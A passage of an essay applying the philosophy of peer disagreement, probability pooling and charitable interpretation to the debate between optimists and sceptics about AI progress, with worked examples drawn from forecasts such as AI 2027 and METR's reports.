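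One suggestion is to imagine being the other person. A sceptic who thinks sceptics are the clearer thinkers would presumably think the same of optimists if they were an optimist. If so, the belief depends on who holds it and isn't evidence about who is right.

One reply is that priors may reasonably differ. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that theorists disagree about this, and that some regard a prior as no more open to criticism than a taste. I don't think theory alone offers a better reply, because the argument is about people in general. One person's self-flattery is enough to keep a disagreement going, but we can't tell from the argument which of the two people is flattering themselves, or rule out that one of them does know more.

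An experiment in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) points to a slightly different cause. Disagreement persisted even when participants had enough information to agree. They discounted information that reached them through other people's actions, but used it when they saw it directly. They may have been too sceptical about how well others make decisions. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, optimists and sceptics will persuade each other more by showing the records behind their forecasts than by repeating the forecasts.

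### How far to move towards an equal

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. They call such people epistemic peers. Conciliationists think that peers who disagree should move their beliefs towards each other, while steadfast theorists think that a person may keep their original belief.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which a person who disagrees with a peer should think the peer equally likely to be right. Elga imagines two friends who watch many horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose that in each disagreement, one friend is 70% confident of being right. After 25 disagreements, that friend would be about 98% sure of having been right more often than the other, and so of being the better judge. Elga thinks it would be absurd to become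 this confident without checking any results, even if that friend really were the better judge.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the best-known example. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen concludes that both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. This holds even if one of them was very confident at first, because the other's record is just as good.

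If the friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill, the first person can dismiss it. Christensen explains the difference by requiring that a person's reason for attributing the error to the other not depend on the reasoning in dispute. "It's $43, so she is wrong" fails this test. The first person passes it by reasoning that a common-sense check is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend probably hasn't made one.

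Both sides of the AI debate often lack independent grounds for dismissing each other. An optimist who says that doubters of the acceleration can't have looked at the data is using the disputed conclusion to discredit them. A sceptic does the same by treating a forecast of automated research by 2028 as proof that the forecaster is gullible. Either side may fairly dismiss an obviously wrong claim, such as a revenue forecast larger than the world economy or a denial that models can do something users watch them do every day.

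Thomas Kelly, a philosopher whom both Elga and Christensen quote, thinks that the original evidence still counts. If two people read the same evidence differently, the more reasonable one is usually the one who read it correctly, and that person needn't give up that reading because the other made a mistake. This argument has some force, because both people may have misread the evidence, and a figure halfway between two bad readings doesn't become reasonable just because they agreed on it.

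Kelly's view is harder to act on. Misreading the evidence feels much like reading it well, so the person who misread it and the person who read it well will both conclude that they are entitled to keep their belief. Richard Foley, a philosopher who defends the steadfast view, goes further and holds that when somebody disagrees with him, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Christensen replies that the disagreement is equally a sign that Foley has made a mistake. Before they start reasoning, two peers would each say that if they came to disagree, they were equally likely to be the one in error, even knowing that each would end up with arguments that seemed convincing.

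Peter van Inwagen, another critic, worries that conciliation would leave people with no convictions about politics, religion or philosophy. Elga answers that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those other questions, so she has a reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets those views aside, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

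Optimists and sceptics about AI have a weaker version of the same excuse for discounting the other side's views. They disagree about benchmarks, economic history and the honesty of laboratories at once, but many of the connected questions about AI are answered within a year or two, so each side can check how often the other was right without relying on its own worldview. Elga also says that two people who share a good deal of common ground, as many in this debate do, should give each other's views significant weight.

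### Conciliation applied to itself

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and many able philosophers reject it. Someone who follows it should therefore become less confident in it, and perhaps stop following it.

Some conciliationists accept the first part. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident than he would be if all excellent epistemologists agreed with him, but probably still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". Conciliationism can still be true even if nobody should be certain of it, and someone who is only 60% confident that peers deserve equal weight still has a good reason to move partway towards their views.

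Other conciliationists say their rule doesn't apply to disagreements about the rule itself. They argue that a basic rule for weighing advice can't coherently require people to abandon it on advice. This exemption looks rather convenient, but a steadfast rule has a related problem, because it allows everyone with a bad rule to keep that rule.

### Whether the evidence permits more than one credence

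Perhaps both people are reasonable. Permissivists think that two people can respond rationally to the same evidence and still end up with different credences. Their opponents accept the uniqueness thesis, which is that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim.

Christensen tests permissivism with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and its rival fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives more weight to simplicity and is 65% confident of the first theory, while the other gives more weight to fit and is only 35% confident of it. The first theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that the colleague's view is just as well supported. If the colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate, the first doctor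 has no reason to rely on their own way instead and put the patient through the treatment, and if it is less accurate, it isn't equally rational.

People who forecast AI weigh similar considerations differently. Some put more weight on a simple trend line, and others on the many ways in which past technologies fell behind their trend lines. The evidence probably doesn't settle the right balance to the nearest percentage point, and Christensen allows that the one rational response may be a range of credences. On a permissive view, several different credences can be reasonable, but only within a range. If the evidence allowed anything from 10% to 30%, people at 2% and 50% would both be outside it. An official or investor whose decisions affect others would still have Christensen's reason to consider the whole range, even if their own number was permissible.

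### Who is a peer on AI

Elga defines a peer as someone you would have expected, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed about it. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on intelligence or credentials. Who counts as a peer can differ from question to question.

Someone who builds AI systems has probably seen models that outsiders have not, and is well placed to predict next year's benchmark scores. A professional forecaster is practised at turning vague impressions into probabilities, but their track record may come from predicting elections and wars a few months ahead. A scholar who studies how technologies spread knows how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool, but may know little about what the next model can do.

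It can therefore be a mistake to treat the three as peers on a single question. Suppose the claim is that AI will double the growth rate of the American economy by 2035, and that this requires AI systems much better than today's. Suppose also that a builder sees a 60% chance that such systems arrive in time and a 70% chance that growth doubles if they do, which gives 42% overall. The scholar's estimates are 20% and 10%, which give 2%. Averaging the final answers gives 22%. But somebody who trusts the builder about the systems and the scholar about their spread should multiply 60% by 10% and get 6%. This works only if both have the same systems in mind. If the scholar's 10% is for a better chatbot and the builder's 60% is for something that can do any office job, the product is meaningless.

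Most readers are not peers of any of these people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, assessments by third parties (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice often can't check an expert's premises, but can see whether one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered. Goldman regards this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and warns that quick, fluent answers may show only practice in debating. Credentials help less than usual in disagreements about AI progress, because a doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone understands the models, but not that they can forecast progress or predict what employers will do.

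Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. An ordinary person in 2000 couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. People can check predictions about AI in the same way, often within months. They can therefore compare how well different people predict next year's models, although a good record on those predictions is weaker evidence that someone is right about the economy of 2040.

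Some philosophers doubt this approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that novices have little hope of settling the experts' question for themselves, but recommends giving up the novice's problem as Goldman posed it. Someone who can't tell which experts are more reliable may have to settle for a middling credence with a lot of uncertainty around it.

### Insiders, critics and their interests

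Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, because the companies may have backed more promising drugs, but the difference is still a good reason to ask who paid for the research.

AI insiders have a similar conflict of interest, but they also have evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the material redacted from METR's report on Anthropic. A rough likelihood ratio can account for both. Suppose an insider with shares in the company would predict fast progress with probability 0.98 if it is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. That prediction favors fast progress by only about 1.6 to 1. If the same insider predicts slow progress, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.4, a ratio of 20 to 1 against fast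 progress. Statements therefore deserve far more weight when they go against the speaker's own interest.

It isn't always clear which forecast serves a speaker's interests. A company that wants investors to expect rapid progress may want regulators to expect more modest progress. When an Anthropic co-founder said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, he may have been candid, cautious about the law, or both.

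Self-selection would be a problem even if nobody at an AI laboratory owned shares in it. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply for jobs there, and those who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. If 90% of a laboratory's researchers expected fast progress before they joined, the fact that 90% expect it now is little evidence of what they have seen inside. It would be more useful to compare how their forecasts changed after they joined with how the forecasts of similar outsiders changed over the same period.

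Critics have interests too. A writer who has built an audience by doubting AI may lose subscribers by becoming less skeptical, and an editor who wants a dissenting view will call someone who reliably dissents. The calculation for insiders therefore applies to critics in reverse. Another column about AI's failures should shift the odds very little, while a concession such as Marcus's praise for Mythos's coding should shift them more. Optimists who earn a living from dramatic forecasts also have audiences to keep. Cowen and Hanson observe that people can show off their independence and intelligence by inventing an original position and defending it, and both sides face that temptation.

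Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again. His example is a research community that exaggerates its results to outsiders to win funding. AI research depends heavily on money from people who expect it to succeed. Research on the dangers of AI depends on donors who take those dangers seriously, which usually means taking fast progress seriously.

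### Why counting heads misleads

Another person's opinion should count only for what it adds to the opinions already counted, as with benchmarks that share a cause. A thousand people who repeat a rumour are no better evidence than the person who started it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that if one expert, Y, is just as likely to agree with another, X, when a claim is false as when it is true, Y's agreement adds nothing. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

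Suppose ten commentators expect fast progress because they all trust the same scenario, and two economists who worked separately expect slow progress. If each independent judgement has a likelihood ratio of 3, the ten commentators count as one judgement and contribute 3 to 1 in favour of fast progress, while the two economists contribute 9 to 1 against. A reader who began at 50% on fast progress should therefore end at 25%, even though ten of the twelve people expect it. The same arithmetic would favour fast progress if the optimists had worked separately and the sceptics had all relied on one essay.

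In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can clearly matter in at least one case: if they chose whom to follow by checking several people's records, their choice is evidence that the person they chose is reliable. Ten commentators who tested a forecast before adopting it also provide more evidence for it than ten who passed it on untested.

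When people form their opinions independently, the number on each side should count for a lot. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have each assessed a question separately and reached the opposite answer, their view should far outweigh one's own.

### Combining two credences

Suppose an optimist gives an event a 50% chance, a sceptic gives it 2%, and a reader who trusts them equally wants a single number. The plain average is 26%. The reader could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, so the geometric mean is 1 to 7, or a 12.5% chance.

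The two methods behave differently when new evidence arrives. This is what happens if a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 comes in:

| Method | Before the result | Combine, then update | Update both, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | 58% | 44% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 36% | 36% |

If the reader takes a plain average, the answer depends on whether they hear the opinions or the result first, although the information is the same. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) identifies this kind of problem in Elga's framework. The geometric mean avoids the problem here, which is the main argument for using it.

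The plain average has a good defence too. If the reader thinks each person is equally likely to have the right number to adopt, the rules of probability require 26%. Plain averaging also gives consistent answers when someone divides a question into parts. Suppose the optimist splits the 50% into 25% for 2027 and 25% for 2028, and the sceptic splits the 2% into 1% for each year. Plain averaging gives 13% for each year, which adds up to 26%. The geometric method gives about 5.5% for each year, which adds up to 11%, but it gave 12.5% for the two years together.

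Neither kind of averaging is right when the two people have independent evidence. If both started at 10%, the optimist's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9 and the sceptic's had a ratio of 9/49. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives a probability of 15.5%. The combined probability can also fall outside the range of the two opinions. If two people started at 50% and separately reached 80%, they should both be at 94% after sharing their evidence, but either kind of averaging would leave them at 80%.

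So "equal weight" doesn't name a single procedure. Elga says that his view doesn't always mean averaging credences, and *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) finds that several obvious ways of making the idea precise are untenable.

The choice between the plain average and the geometric mean matters most when somebody gives an extreme number. If the sceptic said 0.02% instead of 2%, the plain average would fall only from 26% to 25%, while the geometric mean would fall from 12.5% to 1.4%. The larger drop is appropriate if the sceptic has strong evidence for the smaller figure, but a serious mistake if they just meant "very unlikely". Before taking a geometric mean, a reader should ask the sceptic what justifies 0.02% rather than 2%, and ask an optimist at 99.98% why they didn't say 98%.

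## Interpreting the other side charitably

A person has to understand an opinion before deciding how much weight it deserves. The usual advice is to follow the principle of charity, which means interpreting someone's words as the most reasonable claim they could plausibly have meant. Philosophers first proposed the principle to explain how people understand each other, though people who argue about AI mostly treat it as good manners.

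Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. He imagined a man called Charles who makes several statements about "Caesar". Most are true of Julius Caesar, but Charles also says that Caesar married Boadicea. Wilson proposed taking "Caesar" to mean whichever person makes the largest number of the statements true. On that reading, Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

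In 1960 W. V. Quine applied the idea of charitable interpretation to a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. If the translations make the speakers deny something obvious, the linguist has more likely mistranslated them than found people that foolish. In the 1970s Donald Davidson went further and argued that a listener has to assume a speaker is right about most things, because working out what someone's words mean requires some idea of what they believe, and vice versa. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. Two people who argue over whether a language model "reasons" may also be using the word differently.

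Under Davidson's principle of charity, we interpret other people by assuming that they share most of our ordinary beliefs, such as that computers need electricity. Despite its name, the principle gives no reason to think that someone's particular opinion, such as a forecast about AI in 2028, is right.

In debate, charity is a rule for interpreting individual arguments, and people can break it. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) cites the philosopher Trudy Govier's version, "interpret as well as you can", which means reading accurately by noticing irony, qualifications and context. For example, a reader who takes Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" to mean "unimportant" has misunderstood them, because their standard examples of normal technology are electricity and the internet.

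### Restating an argument and improving it

Steelmanning, which people often confuse with charity, means building the strongest version of a position, even if nobody has put it that way. Younis points out that an accurate restatement attributes to speakers only what they are committed to, while a strengthened one can distort their view as a straw man does. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this distortion the iron man, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) argues that it can be a fallacy.

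Suppose a sceptic says that language models only predict the next word and so will never do a scientist's job. An optimist might improve this argument by saying instead that models don't learn from experience on the job as people do, and that nobody knows how soon that will change. An optimist who wants an accurate credence should think about the improved argument, but the sceptic never made it and might reject it. An optimist who answers it hasn't answered the sceptic, and will overestimate how good the sceptic's reasons were.

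Sceptics can make the same mistake with someone who points to a rising line on a graph and says it will keep rising. They might credit the speaker with a model of computing power, investment and research staff that the speaker has never considered, and then treat the speaker's confidence as support for that model.

Accurate restatement, by contrast, will miss a good argument for the other side's conclusion if everyone on that side argues badly. It is the right method for judging how far to trust a forecaster, because that requires knowing the forecaster's real reasons. But judging whether progress will be fast requires the best reasons available, whoever thought of them.

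### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took his rules for criticism from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, partly from memory of their letters. He asks critics to do four things in order:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that most people would dispute.
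3. Mention anything learned from the other person.
4. Only then begin to criticise.

Restating the other person's view is useful because they can tell you if you have it wrong. For example, in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, supposed that Epoch AI's researchers expect slower change mostly because new technology takes so long to spread. He then added a note that someone from Epoch had told him this wasn't true.

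In three experiments by Younis, people read exchanges about charitable giving and judged speakers who misrepresented their opponents to be less trustworthy and less reasonable. But in a 2009 experiment on fictitious political candidates, which Younis reviews, a straw man had no effect overall and helped the candidate who used it when readers thought the election was in a distant state. A straw man may also easily win over people who follow AI casually. None of these experiments measured whether restating an opponent's view helps the speaker understand it.

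### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011. A person passes by stating the opposing view so well that people who hold it can't tell the statement from one of their own. To apply the test to AI progress, a few optimists and sceptics would each write two paragraphs, one for each side. After someone removed the names and shuffled the paragraphs, sceptics would try to pick out the sceptical paragraphs written by optimists, and optimists would do the same for the optimistic paragraphs.

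In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested how well people in Britain could imitate their opponents' reasons on Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. Six hundred people each gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. An imitation passed if people who held the opposing position agreed with it about as much as they did with genuine reasons, or more. About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

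Those figures may make the writers look slightly better than they should, because the researchers removed insults before the raters read what they wrote. For example, one person described vaccine refusers as idiots who think they will become magnetic, and the raters saw the claim about magnetism but not the insult.

People who passed thought better of their opponents, though only slightly on Brexit, where 41% of them rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. Reading a lot about the topic or often arguing with opponents didn't make people more likely to pass. People who have followed AI for years therefore shouldn't assume they know what the other side thinks.

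Americans did even better in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Half of 902 writers explained why they belonged to their own party, and the other half pretended to belong to the opposing party. Another 746 people tried to spot the pretenders and did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the real and fake statements did differ in ways that human readers missed.

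People did worse in other studies. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare to describe each other's arguments, and according to Experimental History they did it badly. In a 1972 study that Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of 40 statements that doves had written on their behalf, but they also rejected 11 of 40 that other hawks had written.

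Writing a paragraph as the other side would is an easy test, since a sceptic can imitate an optimist by mentioning METR's chart and a date. Follow-up questions would make it harder, because a sceptic who knows which graph optimists cite might not know which result would make them stop relying on it.

### Whether arguing the other side changes minds

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people, mostly students, argue for either their own view or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Judges rewarded those who argued well and seemed sincere. People who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by about 0.9 standard deviations. Two to six weeks later, they were still about 0.7 standard deviations from where they had started. Those who wrote for their own side barely moved.

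That is a large effect, but only 52 people were in the writing groups, and the result doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The researchers chose at random who would argue the opposite side, and those people moved towards it whichever side it was. They may have found good reasons they had overlooked, or they may have talked themselves into the other view. By the martingale rule, if a sceptic already knows that spending an afternoon writing the optimists' case will make them more optimistic, they should either update now or distrust the change the writing produces.

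The exercise also made people feel warmer towards their opponents. The extra warmth soon faded among those who had only written, but lasted among those who had debated from the opposite side.

### Double crux

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree and are willing to cooperate. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. They look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that would change both their minds about the first. CFAR's procedure has five steps:

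1. Find a disagreement, which can be a difference in credence.
2. Define the terms and choose a specific, observable case.
3. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and the two compare lists.
4. Both imagine learning the answer, and check that they really would change their minds.
5. Repeat with the new claim if it is still too vague to settle.

Suppose an optimist gives 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 and a sceptic gives 10%. They consider whether OpenAI's agents will complete 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027, up from 35% in October 2026. Their answers might be:

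| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that agents reach 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Superhuman researcher before 2029, if they do | 70% | 55% |
| Superhuman researcher before 2029, if they don't | 20% | 5% |
| Superhuman researcher before 2029, overall | 50% | 10% |

The optimist and the sceptic are 40 points apart now, but will be only 15 points apart once they know how the agents did, whatever the result. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how well agents will do over the next year. If the sceptic had said 12% and 10% in the middle rows, the agents' success rate would be a crux for the optimist alone, and they would have to keep looking for one they share.

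The evidence that double crux works is anecdotal. CFAR drew on its own workshops and asked readers to send in their experiences. Sabien's handbook version, *Double Crux*, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative". Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial. The method also needs two people who want to find the truth, and CFAR warns that a hostile partner may see a request for their underlying reasons as a trap.

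### Turning slogans into claims

"Language models have hit a wall" and "AGI by 2027" are hard to argue about because each can mean several things. People define AGI (artificial general intelligence) in many ways. Astral Codex Ten uses the term for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Even "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

The table gives one possible version of each slogan for each of the four meanings of pace. The thresholds are illustrative, and a speaker might want to change them.

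| Meaning of pace | "Language models have hit a wall" | "AGI by 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-specified tasks | The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by less than 5 points during 2027 | By 31 December 2027, one system will outscore human experts on every benchmark in OpenAI's GPT-5 report |
| Reliability in real work | In October 2027, OpenAI's agents will complete less than 40% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks | By 31 December 2027, one system will perform as well as the current staff in 90% of a random sample of knowledge-work jobs |
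| Effect on the economy | The combined revenue of the leading AI companies will grow less than 1.5-fold in 2027 | By 31 December 2027, AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs |
| AI-driven acceleration | At the end of 2027, METR will find that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by less than 1.2 times | By 31 December 2027, a leading company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI |

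The index has recently grown by 14 points a year, so "have hit a wall" is false as a description of scores so far. Some people who use the phrase mean something narrower, such as that making models bigger brings little improvement unless companies also train them to reason at length. Epoch found a steeper trend for reasoning models, which fits that view. But if companies have found a way past that limit, its existence is little help in predicting how fast AI will progress.

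A person can accept one row and reject the next. Someone who expects a system to beat experts on every benchmark in 2027 may still think it absurd that AI will be doing half of all office jobs by December of that year. People arguing about "AGI by 2027" should therefore say which row they mean before they compare probabilities.

### A missing number and a misread date

Some sceptics refuse to give a probability for very fast progress, and optimists often take this to mean "about 1%". But 1% is a strong claim, since it means being nearly certain that such progress won't happen and expecting to stay that certain. A person who declines to give a number may think that the question is too vague, that no available method deserves trust, or that the arguments are too weak to be worth quantifying.

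Optimists also decline to give exact figures. McCandlish, for example, said it was "hard to say exactly how much" Anthropic had sped up. A sceptic who took that to mean "not much" would have made the same mistake.

When someone gives no number for how soon they expect advanced AI, it is still charitable to ask an easier question, such as whether they would be more surprised by a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 or by none before 2040. This is better than dropping the subject, because their plans still depend on a number.

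Forecasters have the opposite problem, because readers take any date they mention as a firm prediction. Alexander listed his views in 2026 after a quarrel with someone who had misread them. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the single scenario he thought most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

He helped write *AI 2027*, but when it came out he said there was only about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as they do in the scenario. The story he considers most likely has AGI arriving in 2031, and his median is 2034. The median is later because his probabilities have a long tail, since AGI can't arrive much sooner than 2027 but could come many decades later.

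If 2027 ends without AGI, someone will surely say that Alexander was wrong, although he gave that outcome a 75% chance. Ruling out the years through 2027 should by itself move his median to about 2039, assuming he spreads his probability evenly between 2034 and 2045.

Giving probabilities alongside a story doesn't protect a forecaster from all criticism, because a forecaster who puts a year in a title knows people will remember that year. Anyone who grades *AI 2027* should judge it on the probabilities its authors gave as well as on the story, and may fairly object if they publicised the story much more than the probabilities.

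### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" led to the most serious attempt by opposing sides of this debate to understand each other. In July 2025, people from both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a statement from his conversations with them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

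The statement depends on defining "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that until strong AGI arrived, AI would be a normal technology. It would spread gradually, and people whose tasks it took over would probably move to other tasks. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

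They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on nearly all the benchmarks in use. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely agreed. Those three had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. When *AI 2027* came out that April, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so even then none of them had a median as early as 2027.

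Both groups expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so AI should not control critical systems. They wanted companies to be open about safety, outside auditors to check them, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. They also thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and dangerous for any company to achieve very rapid progress in secret.

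They still disagreed about a great deal:

| Question | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| How far are benchmark scores from real usefulness? | There is an important gap, but some benchmarks are good evidence about automating AI research | Very far; people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
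| Can a company build strong AGI in a laboratory? | More likely than not within ten years, once AI automates AI research | No; it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What happens if AI improves itself? | A rapid rise in ability | Something else, such as a lack of real-world data, holds it back |

The statement deserves more weight than a list of points on which optimists agree, because each group had reason to resist the other's wording. But both groups could still be wrong about a point they share. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. After the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a year later, whether that expectation holds depends heavily on what counts as "independently".

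Some of the common ground has since disappeared. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, as Zvi reported. Such AI would be close to strong AGI, so the forecast is hard to reconcile with "probably not before 2029".

Both groups wrote that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Neither group had said whether a doubling would be dramatic, so the vague wording lets each claim to have expected it.

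The two groups expected much the same things until strong AGI, so ordinary news from the next few years would do little to settle which was right. They knew this, and said they were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures they predicted. The Normal Technology authors had already written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

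### When charity goes wrong

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a way to exploit generous readers. A speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when someone objects, and returns to the bold one when the critic has left. Shackel named the tactic after the motte-and-bailey castle, which had a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend (the bailey) and a cramped but easily defended tower (the motte). An optimist may tell an audience that AI will run the economy by 2030, then tell a critic that we should merely prepare for the possibility. A sceptic may call the whole boom fake, then say they only meant that benchmarks don't measure everything.

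A charitable reader who always chooses the modest claim makes it easy for a speaker to switch between a bold claim and a modest one. It is better to ask the speaker which claim they stand by, write down the answer, and quote it if they return to the bold claim. But critics need to check that the same person made both claims. Thousands of people are optimists or sceptics about AI, and someone who holds the modest view isn't retreating just because a louder ally holds the bold one.

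A critic can mislead by choosing the weakest of an opponent's real arguments, even if every quotation is accurate. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described this tactic in 2006, and it is now called the weak man. A sceptic could attack METR's report by discussing only the Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, to which METR gave little weight. An optimist could dismiss the whole sceptical case by refuting somebody who says that chatbots are useless. Refuting a weak argument is fair if many people believe it and the critic says that stronger ones exist.

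The most common failure of charity may be using it to excuse a mistake. Suppose a commentator wrote in 2025 that AI progress had stopped. A charitable reader might now say the commentator only meant that bigger models were bringing smaller gains. Before seeing the statement, the reader might reasonably think an informed person was four times as likely to hold this modest view as the bold one. But suppose people with the bold view would write "progress has stopped" 80% of the time, and people with the modest view only 10% of the time. The odds for the modest view then fall from 4:1 to (4 × 0.1):(1 × 0.8), or 1:2, so the commentator probably meant the bold claim and was wrong.

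It is best to settle what a forecast means before anyone knows the result. Once the result is known, readers can ask how they would have understood the same sentence from someone on the other side. An optimist who accepts a fellow optimist's explanation that "by 2027" was only a scenario should also accept a sceptic's explanation that "a wall" was only a figure of speech, or reject both.

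## Motivated dismissal and uncritical acceptance

People can interpret a claim fairly and still judge the evidence for it unfairly. Motivated dismissal means rejecting evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome, usually by checking it more strictly than evidence for a welcome conclusion. Uncritical acceptance means believing a welcome claim without those checks. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Almost every claim about AI would pass the first test but fail the second.

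### Experiments on unequal scrutiny

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the death-penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues later reanalysed. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students, so that neither method was always paired with the same finding. Students still judged whichever study supported their view to be better done and more convincing. At the end, both groups said they held their original views more strongly.

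Psychologists call the lopsided ratings biased assimilation, and later studies have often found it. The evidence that views harden is weaker, because Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues made that comparison in 1993, they found little sign of polarization, even though students again reported it.

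Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people also stop checking sooner when they like the answer. They had students test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. They told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news waited about half a minute longer before accepting the result. Roughly half of them repeated the test, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others.

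Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this. They showed 1,111 American adults invented data, which for some participants described a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks good at a glance because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Numerate people did better than others on the skin cream, but on the gun ban they were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their political side. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points.

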